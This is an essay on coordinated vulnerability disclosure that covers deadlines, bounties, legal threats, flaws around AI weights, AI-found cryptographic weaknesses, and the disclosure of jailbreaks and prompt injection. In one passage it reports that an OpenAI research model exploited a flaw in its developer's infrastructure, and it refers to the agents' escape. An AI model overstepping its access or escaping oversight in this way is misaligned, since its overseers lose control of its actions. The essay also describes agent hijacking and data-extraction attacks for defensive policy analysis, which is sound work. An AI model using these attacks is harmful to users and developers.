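People who find vulnerabilities often publish a dated log with their results. *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, reproduces a 2011 log about a product from the software company CyberLink. The disclosure started well but ended badly, and is an example of where the process can fail.

| Step | What the 2002 draft asked for | What happened with CyberLink in 2011 |
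|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder sends the vendor all known details and records the date | 11 October, one day after the finder discovered the bug |
| Acknowledgement | A reply within 7 days | The same day; CyberLink asked for demonstration code and got it |
| Investigation | An update every 7 days | 27 October: the finder also told a CERT. 31 October: CyberLink said it would look into the code |
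| Fix | An attempt within 30 days | 9 November: CyberLink updated the product, but the demonstration code still worked |
| Identifier | Not a separate step | None in the log |
| Publication | On a date both sides agree, with up to 30 more days before the details | 9 December: CyberLink had stopped answering, so the finder published the code |

The vendor had 59 days, more than CERT/CC would have given it. Its update came on day 29, within the draft's target, but did not remove the flaw. Ruohonen and colleagues treat such failed fixes as a recurring theme in the cases they read, along with vendors who fix a flaw silently and never tell the finder.

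When disclosure goes more smoothly, the flaw also gets a CVE identifier, usually shortly before publication. MITRE set up the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) in 1999 so that everyone would use the same name for the same flaw. CVE-2016-7613, for example, is a flaw that Project Zero reported to Apple. The identifier contains a year and a serial number, but no information about how to exploit the flaw. Administrators can use it to see that a vendor's patch notes, a CERT/CC warning and a scanning tool's results all concern one flaw, which they might otherwise count three times. Many large vendors now assign the identifiers for their own products.

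Disclosure becomes harder when many vendors share a flaw, because the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the others' products. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response, and on 8 July the vendors released their patches together. Under an embargo, everyone who knew the details was supposed to keep them secret until Kaminsky's talk in August, but the details appeared on a blog 13 days after the patches. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties and asks vendors not to either, because in its experience such arrangements leak, slow down patches and admit people by inconsistent criteria.

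### Why a deadline moves vendors

A vendor pays to fix a flaw in its software, while most of the harm from leaving it unfixed falls on customers. While the flaw is secret, the vendor can delay the fix at little cost to itself. Publication changes this by letting customers, journalists and competitors see both the flaw and the delay. The finder can usually get the vendor to act without publishing early, as long as the vendor believes the finder would.

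That belief is fragile, because a finder who wants to protect users will hesitate to put them at risk by publishing. A vendor who knows this can keep asking for another month. With a fixed deadline, announced in advance and applied to everyone, the finder no longer has to decide case by case. Google founded Project Zero in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, and early in 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. It then introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors who were about to release a fix. Apart from these grace periods, it has granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors.

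Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether disclosure speeds up patches, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster and flaws that CERT/CC had not handled more slowly, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software. In the 2010 journal version, *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior*, the team expressed the main result as a rise of nearly two and a half times in the instantaneous probability of a patch, which is the chance, at any given moment, that a vendor who has not yet released a patch does so.

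This study is observational, and finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. It plotted data from the same team for 2001 to 2003 as a simple survival curve, which shows how many flaws remained unpatched over time. The two results need not conflict, because if finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, private reporting will look fast in a simple plot. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only as far as the records capture it.

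Project Zero's record also suggests that deadlines lead vendors to patch faster. By July 2025 it had tracked 2,131 vulnerabilities under its deadline and published 95 without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Of the 1,927 reported since the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures have no control group, and they come from large vendors dealing with a famous team. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others reported.

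Less prominent finders had a harder time. Ruohonen and colleagues started from 36,191 entries in a public database of exploits and read the 4,867 that contained the words "disclose" or "contact". Where the dates allowed a calculation, finders had waited a median of about a month before publishing, and half of the vendors who replied did so within roughly a day. But many vendors never replied, and the averages exclude them. Some of those who did reply said that the product was too old to support, that the flaw was a deliberate feature, or that they had no time.

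Project Zero has also changed its rules to stop vendors from meeting the deadline with poor work. Until 2020 it could publish a flaw as soon as a fix came out, so vendors who worked quickly had less time to distribute the fix. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes the change to a full 90 days whether or not a fix came sooner, partly to encourage more thorough patches. In 2021 the team began to wait 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. In 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so. Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker's fix is no use to phone owners until the phone makers include it in an update, and that with early notice those companies know to watch for one. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows, for instance, that Apple received a report about macOS on 30 October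 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, but does not describe the flaw.

### Does publication arm attackers?

Publishing attack code sometimes helps attackers. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database software at the Black Hat conference and showed sample code. The Slammer worm later infected 75,000 machines within minutes. Litchfield came to think that its author had probably used the code as a template, and he then doubted whether publishing such code was always worth it.

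More systematic evidence comes from the security companies Kenna Security and Cyentia, which analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They concluded that publishing an exploit before a patch exists does not make companies fix the problem more urgently (TMCnet, 2020). Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* puts the attackers' average advantage in such cases at 47 days. In about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them. Kenna has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with prioritising patches, and a sample of only exploited flaws cannot show how many published flaws attackers ignore. The finding is also mainly about exploit code that appears before a patch, which coordinated disclosure usually prevents, so it is a better argument against full disclosure than against deadlines.

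Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws has a neutral effect on attackers in the short term. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several vulnerabilities, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Attackers who can build the rest of the chain could generally have found another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and attackers who use a published flaw are more likely to be detected. Project Zero considers this small harm outweighed by the lasting benefit of faster patches for all the other flaws.

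This answer assumed that turning a report into an attack took a lot of work. Language models have made it much easier, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox illustrate. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero now thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately. Publishing is therefore more dangerous than it was in 2019, but secrecy is also less useful, because a model that helps one person find a flaw can help another find it too.

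### The shorter deadlines of 2026

Project Zero decided that the second change matters more. Silvanovich (2026) announced its new policy in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026, writing that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. The team will publish each one 90 days after reporting it. That deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The policy removes the grace period and the extra month after a fix. The publication date no longer depends on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, partly because the team cannot keep negotiating that question for so many vulnerabilities. The policy keeps exceptions for flaws that are already public or that attackers already use, and Silvanovich expects to keep making rare exceptions for hardware.

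The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still speeding up their work. They also feared that engineers would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones, or that vendors who could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response to these concerns. It may not be enough for small vendors, given that CERT/CC rejected a 30-day limit as unrealistic in 2000.

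Three days later Anthropic, which uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, shortened its own deadline. From 1 January 2027 it will give vendors 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason, that different finders increasingly find the same bug. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and it includes patches or other guidance with its reports where it can.

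The two policies differ on whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's severity tiers make more sense for a maintainer with a long queue, who has to choose what to fix first. The policies also differ on what happens after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it shares full technical details, while Silvanovich thinks such a wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. The value of waiting depends on how many attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and that number is growing.

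### Lawsuits, arrests and safe harbours

A disclosure deadline puts no pressure on a vendor that can stop the finder from publishing. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, while he was in Las Vegas for the hacker conference DEF CON. Sklyarov had worked on software that removed the copy protection from Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors charged him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a law against breaking such protection. His supporters pointed out that the software was legal in Russia. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer, ElcomSoft.

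In 2005, Cisco tried to suppress a talk by Michael Lynn, who had found a way to run an attacker's code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Lynn quit his job at Internet Security Systems shortly before presenting the research at Black Hat. Cisco had the slides cut out of the conference materials, seized CDs that contained the research, and took legal action over trade secrets. Schneier objected that companies that can suppress news of their flaws have no incentive to fix them.

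In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a restraining order against three MIT students days before they were due to explain at DEF CON how to put more than $600 on a subway ticket. The authority had attached their slides and confidential report to its court papers, and both leaked. A judge lifted the order later that month, after the conference. The students had met the authority's staff beforehand and planned to leave out key details, but they had given only about two weeks' notice. Critics thought this was too short, while others replied that the authority could have asked for more time.

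Such cases deterred more people than those directly involved. In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American agency, brought companies, researchers and civil society groups together to study disclosure. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a report by the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, surveyed 414 security researchers, 60% of whom gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Poor communication from vendors also helps explain why coordination fails. Although 95% of the researchers expected the vendor to tell them when it had resolved the problem, only 58% had received such a notice. More than a quarter had gone public because a vendor missed a deadline. The respondents were volunteers who mostly knew the subject already, so the survey probably overstates how common good practice is.

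Companies responded with safe harbours, promises not to sue or report researchers who follow stated rules. The rules typically list which systems researchers may test and forbid them to copy customers' data or disrupt the service. The promise binds only the company that makes it, not prosecutors or other companies whose equipment it uses. American copyright officials added an exemption for security research in the 2010s. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy covers people who test a system to find or fix a flaw and who take care to avoid harm, but not those who demand money for their silence. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw it.

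New laws can reopen questions that researchers thought were settled. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for security research done with a model's help. The bills regulate developers, not researchers. But one of them, in Michigan, calls for developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a developer might respond by blocking a researcher whose legitimate testing looks like an attack.

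### Paying finders

Paying for bug reports was slower to gain acceptance. Netscape offered cash in 1995 for bugs in a test version of its browser, but few companies followed for years. In 2000 rain forest puppy still discouraged payment because it could look like extortion, and suggested credit or a free software licence instead.

Meanwhile, a private market for exploits was growing. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an exploit for a common Linux program for $50,000, with no way to tell whether the price was fair. An acquaintance's sale fell through because the vendor patched the flaw while the buyer and seller were still negotiating. By 2012 a broker was quoting $100,000 to $250,000 for iPhone exploits, with government agencies among the buyers. A buyer who wants to use a flaw needs it to stay unfixed, so each such sale may keep the vendor from learning about it.

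In 2009 Miller, Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi launched the slogan "No More Free Bugs" at a security conference. They argued that vendors had long profited from days or weeks of unpaid work by people who also took the legal risk. Over the following years, bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, became more common. Google started one in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. In 2016 the US Defense Department ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty. It invited hackers, whom it might once have reported to the police, to test its public websites and paid them for the flaws they found.

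A bounty rarely matches what a broker would pay for the best exploits, but it offers a legal sale, public credit and less work, since the finder need not build a reliable attack. Many programmes pay only finders who keep quiet until the company agrees to publication. A finder who accepts gives up the threat to publish that first made vendors act. Money is not most finders' main concern, though. Only 15% of the researchers in the NTIA group's survey expected a payment, while 70% expected regular communication about the bug. People who sell to brokers were presumably less likely to respond.

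### Disclosure that nobody coordinates

*Acknowledging Reality in Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2026 blog post by a practitioner with about 25 years' experience, calls it a myth that full disclosure gave way to responsible and then coordinated disclosure. It argues that full disclosure never went away, and neither did silent fixes, paid research or publication by third parties. People who find vulnerabilities choose among these according to their legal position, their time and who is paying. A volunteer who gets no answer from a vendor, for example, has different options from a consultant under contract. Policies that recognise only coordinated disclosure therefore miss many real vulnerabilities, and defenders who rely on them may not hear of a flaw that affects their systems.

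The author is involved in GCVE, an alternative to CVE that accepts records however the finder published the flaw, and so has an interest in this conclusion. The post also gives no figures. Other evidence is mixed. In the NTIA group's survey, 92% of researchers said they generally coordinate, 4% typically went public and another 4% typically told nobody. But the exploit database that Ruohonen and colleagues searched suggests less coordination, since only about one entry in seven contained either of the words they used to find dealings with a vendor. Many of the other finders may have contacted the vendor without mentioning it. Neither source measures how many flaws finders sell or keep for their own use. Cencini and colleagues cite an estimate, which they treat as uncertain, that up to 17.3% of discoveries stay secret.

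## Disclosing flaws in the software and hardware that hold the weights

AI companies did not write most of the software that surrounds their weights. A developer typically rents servers from a cloud provider and runs its programs in containers, which separate each program from the rest of the machine. An inference server loads the weights and passes customers' requests to the model. The model runs on accelerators, specialised chips whose makers also write their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Some servers add confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. An attacker who breaks one of these layers may be able to copy the weights without finding a flaw in the AI company's own code.

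Security practitioners developed coordinated disclosure for products like these. Thousands of companies use them, outsiders can buy or download a copy and take it apart, and the maker can usually send every user a patch. Coordinated disclosure runs into difficulties when one of those conditions fails.

### Two flaws with a patch and one without

In May 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported flaws in two products made by Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators. One was in the Container Toolkit, which lets containers use Nvidia's chips. A customer of a shared AI service could have used the flaw to break out of a container and reach other customers' data and models on the same machine. The other was a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server, that let an attacker without a password take over the server. Wiz warned that the attacker could then steal the models on it. Nvidia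 fixed the toolkit in about two months and Triton in a little under three, both within the customary 90 days.

Each of these reports helped every cloud provider and AI company that installed the update, including companies Wiz had never heard of. No AI developer could have got the same result by guarding its own network more carefully, because each flaw was in a product it had not helped write.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they recovered secret keys from machines protected by Intel's and AMD's technology. These included the keys an Intel processor uses to prove to a remote customer that its protection is working. The researchers could then also fake the equivalent proof for Nvidia's accelerators. They had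 told the three companies between April and August, but Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products. The weakness comes from the way the chips encrypt memory, so a software update cannot remove it.

*Random Developer's Shortform* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the norm of going public when a vendor fails to act depends on the flaw being fixable. TEE.fail only partly supports this. Nobody can patch the chips, but a company that planned to rely on encryption to protect its weights in somebody else's data centre now knows that it must also control who enters the room. Publishing such a flaw helps users who can change how they use the product, but it helps much less if they have already filled a data centre with the chips and have nothing to replace them with. Protection then depends on restricting physical access and on the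 next purchase of hardware, for which the SL5 Standard sets requirements.

### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

On 23 July 2026, three researchers at the start-up Hacktron began examining the software behind OpenAI's community forum. The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion platform, which uses a small library called libheif to read certain images. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found that the installed copy of libheif lacked some security fixes. The researchers could not turn this into a working attack on the forum until Anthropic released Opus 5, which quickly found a way. Early on 25 July, they controlled the forum.

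They then found a second mistake, in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several services. By exploiting this mistake, they could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code. To prove they had got in, the researchers used that agent to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository.

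The researchers reported the forum break-in through OpenAI's bug bounty programme within a few hours and added the employee accounts to the report that afternoon. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse received a separate report the same day, had a fix ready two days later and published an advisory on 28 July. Hacktron published its account on 13 September, 50 days after reporting.

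The earlier handling of the flaw was less impressive. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that libheif's developers had repaired it about a year earlier. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, explains that the repair never reached the forum because nobody had treated it as a security patch, so the version of Linux underneath Discourse still shipped the old code. The problem in Discourse got a CVE identifier and a severity score, 8.8 out of 10, only after Hacktron's report. Ruohonen and colleagues often found this kind of silent fixing in finders' logs. If the developers had announced a security flaw in 2025, the maintainers of the layers above would have had a reason to update. Hacktron has since traced libheif into software from Slack, Meta and GitHub, so many other companies had the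 same reason to want that announcement.

OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 for the flaw in its own systems, and clarified that its programme excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts. The limit is reasonable, since OpenAI cannot give strangers permission to attack another company's servers. But a spy would not respect it, and Hacktron demonstrated the sign-on flaw by first breaking into something outside the programme. On a strict reading, the three researchers had left the safe harbour before they found anything that OpenAI would pay for, and more cautious people might have stopped there. AI companies could reduce the problem by arranging joint permission with the suppliers whose products connect to their login systems.

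*3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, 张's Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the repository the researchers broke into held algorithmic secrets but no weights, and that OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of private code and its metadata. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, infers from the break-in that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. That is hard to dispute for source code, but it is a guess for weights, because someone with an employee's account would still face any approval rules and bandwidth limits protecting the files, which Hacktron did not test.

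Outsiders rarely find mistakes in how a developer has set up its own systems. They can't download a copy of OpenAI's permission settings to test, and a stranger who probes the servers that hold weights is committing the kind of intrusion the developer is trying to prevent. A developer has to pay testers, under contract, to look for these mistakes, though its own models may also find some. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model discovered and exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a third-party product in the company's testing infrastructure. Still, Hacktron's report and the escape of OpenAI's agents that same month led to broader changes as well as a patch. By 张's account, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that a security audit had found several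 serious problems, which the company had fixed.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

Intelligence agencies keep some of the zero-days they find secret so that they can use them for spying. The American government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which ones to report. Keeping a flaw in a widely used cloud product secret leaves the country's own AI companies exposed to it. How much this matters depends largely on whether anyone else will find the flaw.

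Two studies from 2017 give different estimates of how often someone else finds a known flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, uses records of 207 exploits that a private group held at some time between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed the underlying flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the stockpile. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, uses reports of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in web browsers and Android, to count how often two people reported the same one. It estimates that 15% to 20% are found again within a year.

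The difference grows with time and with the size of the stockpile. If every flaw has the same yearly chance of rediscovery, independent of the other flaws, the two estimates imply the following.

| | RAND's rate (5.7%) | Herr and colleagues' rate (15–20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A given flaw has no second finder after five years | 75% | 33–44% |
| At least one flaw in a stockpile of ten has a second finder within a year | 44% | 80–89% |

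Both studies probably measured their own material correctly. RAND's exploits came from skilled people who wanted flaws that would last, so they avoided ones that other researchers would easily find. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that had been reported to the maker, many of which the reporters may have found with similar tools. A state that wants to steal weights would presumably use the kind of flaw RAND studied. Neither rate includes second finders who also kept quiet, so both underestimate how many people know about a flaw.

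They are also nearly a decade old, and both describe human researchers. If AI systems multiplied the amount of searching by ten and nothing else changed, RAND's 5.7% a year would become 44%, by the same arithmetic as for a stockpile of ten. The true effect could be larger, since many people now search with the same few models, which are likely to find the same flaws. Project Zero and Anthropic both gave such duplication as a reason for shortening their deadlines. It also weakens the case for keeping a zero-day secret, because a government can no longer count on years passing before someone else finds it.

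Cheap searching also widens the range of people who might be second to find a flaw. 张 quotes Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who estimates that until last year a few thousand experts could find such flaws. Criminals can now buy access to AI accounts similar to Hacktron's for as little as $800. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers, described the team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex.

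Repair has become cheaper too. In the final of a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them, for about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. But the failure at OpenAI's forum happened even though a correct patch had existed for a year. Finding flaws in bulk gives maintainers more patches to review, label and pass on to everyone downstream, including AI developers.

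### What a bounty is up against

Hacktron's $6,500 bounty is very small compared with the value of a leading model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, 12,000 times as much. OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $100,000 in March 2025, a ten-thousandth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Other companies pay more for their worst flaws. In October 2025, Apple raised its top award to $2 million, before bonuses, for the kind of attack that spyware companies use against iPhones. A state that valued a model at what it cost to build could still outbid any of these companies.

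Bounties are less hopeless than this comparison suggests. A state pays for a whole operation, in which the flaw is only one step and the other steps can fail. Sellers also have reasons to prefer a smaller but legal payment, as the earlier history of bounties shows. And a company that buys a report can close the way in that a state would have bought, which shuts it to every attacker, including those who found it independently.

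The protection the company gets for its money therefore depends on the rediscovery rate. If few people ever find the same flaw, bounty hunters will mostly report flaws that no spy was using, and the flaws that spies do use will remain unfixed. AI may raise the rate, which would make a reported flaw more likely to be one that an attacker already knows about. Bounties for AI infrastructure should then become a better investment, provided the rules let people test the places attackers would look. It would make sense to pay most for a demonstrated route to the weights, whichever supplier's product it starts in, although no bounty will tempt an insider recruited by a foreign service.

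### AI developers as finders

The companies whose weights need protection now also find many flaws in other people's products. OpenAI published rules for disclosing such flaws in June 2025, when its systems had already discovered zero-days in third-party software. The September version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each finding, including those made by an AI system, before the company sends it. OpenAI keeps reports private by default, but it may publish without the maker's consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, the maker does not respond or act diligently, the law requires it, or publication is essential to protect users or the public interest.

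OpenAI's policy sets no deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this "developer-friendly" and says OpenAI expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to repair. The lack of a deadline helps a volunteer who receives forty reports in a week, but it also removes the fixed date that, on the evidence from Project Zero, gets large vendors to act. From January 2027, Anthropic's policy will instead give vendors 30 or 45 days. Anthropic's shorter limits are better when another model may find the same flaw next week, but only if the maintainer can keep up.

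A company that finds many flaws also holds a growing collection of unrepaired ones, so a thief inside an AI company's network might find, besides the weights, a list of ways into other people's systems. OpenAI restricts access to the mailing list that carries its reports. Under its policy, staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected product and bring in the responsible teams if it does. This is sensible, and it gives OpenAI a head start over every other user in responding to the flaw.

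Anthropic went further and restricted access to the model that finds the flaws. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that Mythos can hack at the level of a nation-state and describe the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. These companies make much of the software and hardware around the weights, so AI developers benefit directly when the companies repair their products.

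Glasswing gives makers a tool for finding flaws, whereas ordinary disclosure gives them a report of one. Makers can use the tool to search their private code, where bounties and independent researchers are least effective. The disadvantage is that Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and it could easily overlook a small project whose library much other software depends on, such as libheif.

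The head start is also temporary. According to Lawfare, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that strong offensive AI can no longer be confined to benign users, because open-weight models have come too close to the frontier. By AISI's estimate, those models lag by four to seven months, so Glasswing's partners had until roughly the autumn of 2026 to use most of their advantage. That is long enough to patch a cloud service but rarely long enough to replace hardware.

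### A weakness that takes years to repair

A weak encryption algorithm is harder to fix than a flaw in any of these products, because no single maker can issue a patch. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another one, and some have built it into equipment they cannot update.

Anthropic disclosed one finding of this kind in more or less the customary way. On 30 November 2026 it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which are new algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. Unreleased models had found the attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic first shared the results with the American government and a group of outside cryptographers. Those who examined the attack judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use, and anyone could check that judgment against the published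 work.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) revealed that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption now used online. The weaknesses are mathematical, are as old as the algorithms, and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the NSA and the government's two main civilian cyber offices had announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

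The fix is to replace the old algorithms with the post-quantum ones. An executive order from June 2026 requires federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum digital signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole migration by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. An embargo that covered the whole federal migration would have to last more than eight years, and the much shorter one on Kaminsky's flaw in the Domain Name System failed within two weeks. Two companies have already found weaknesses independently, so someone else will very likely do so before 2035.

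Some information seems to have leaked already. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out, and inferred that the secret might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean something far short of a practical attack. If these guesses are right, capable adversaries can make them too, and they now know that a search is likely to succeed. But ordinary administrators don't know which of their systems to replace first.

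The secrecy also did other harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that takes important systems down, and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, which would be a modest change. The outside experts who assessed the lattice attack could calm people because they had no product to sell and had seen the work. A similar group could say which systems need attention most urgently without publishing how to attack them.

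The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. When a developer copies weights between data centres, an eavesdropper may be able to record the transfer now and decrypt it in a few years. The model may be commercially outdated by then but still dangerous. Developers therefore have reason to switch these transfers to post-quantum encryption before the rest of their systems.

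Keeping the mathematics secret also depends on keeping the weights secure, because an unreleased model found the weaknesses and could presumably find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on cryptography, but a thief with the weights could get around them. Both companies, which reviewers place at or just below SL3, therefore have to keep their strongest models from being stolen until others have migrated. They report that they have tightened security around those models.

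*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that proposed NSA rules would give the agency a "first look" at findings from AI code-breaking research, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Early notice makes sense if officials use the time to prepare repairs, but the NSA also breaks codes and could exploit a weakness before the public learns of it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information could answer. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

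## Disclosing flaws in how models behave

A model's safeguards can fail even when every server around it is patched. Somebody may find a jailbreak that gets past them, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model later reads and follows (prompt injection). Outsiders find many of these flaws, as they do in software, but coordinated disclosure works less well for models, mainly because it depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw.

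### Why model flaws fit the software norm badly

A jailbreak exploits what a model has learned about language, so the developer can rarely fix it by correcting a line of code. The developer can instead train the model to refuse, train a classifier to recognise similar prompts, or look for accounts that send them. Any of these may stop the reported prompt but miss a reworded version. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies by Piao, Li and Woods, found that Google gives this difficulty as one reason for rejecting reports of jailbreaks, since fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible".

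Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who look for jailbreaks professionally, are more optimistic in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But blocking one class leaves others. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI found that safeguards had improved, but it could still get past them in every system it tested.

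Prompt injections can be easier to deal with, because the damage depends on what the surrounding application lets the model do. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The model may still follow hidden instructions as readily as before, but attackers can no longer use these flaws to take over a session.

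A technique that exploits a flaw in one company's model often works on other companies' models too, probably because developers train similar models on similar data. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) calls such flaws transferable. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too.

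It is harder to tell whether a flaw has been fixed when a model's output is partly random, because a prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a developer makes a change, tries the reported prompt 100 times and never gets a harmful answer. If the prompt still works 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance of 100 failures in a row, so the test does not quite rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied exclude some AI reports because the results are not reproducible. This saves the vendors work, but it can exclude flaws that a patient attacker could use.

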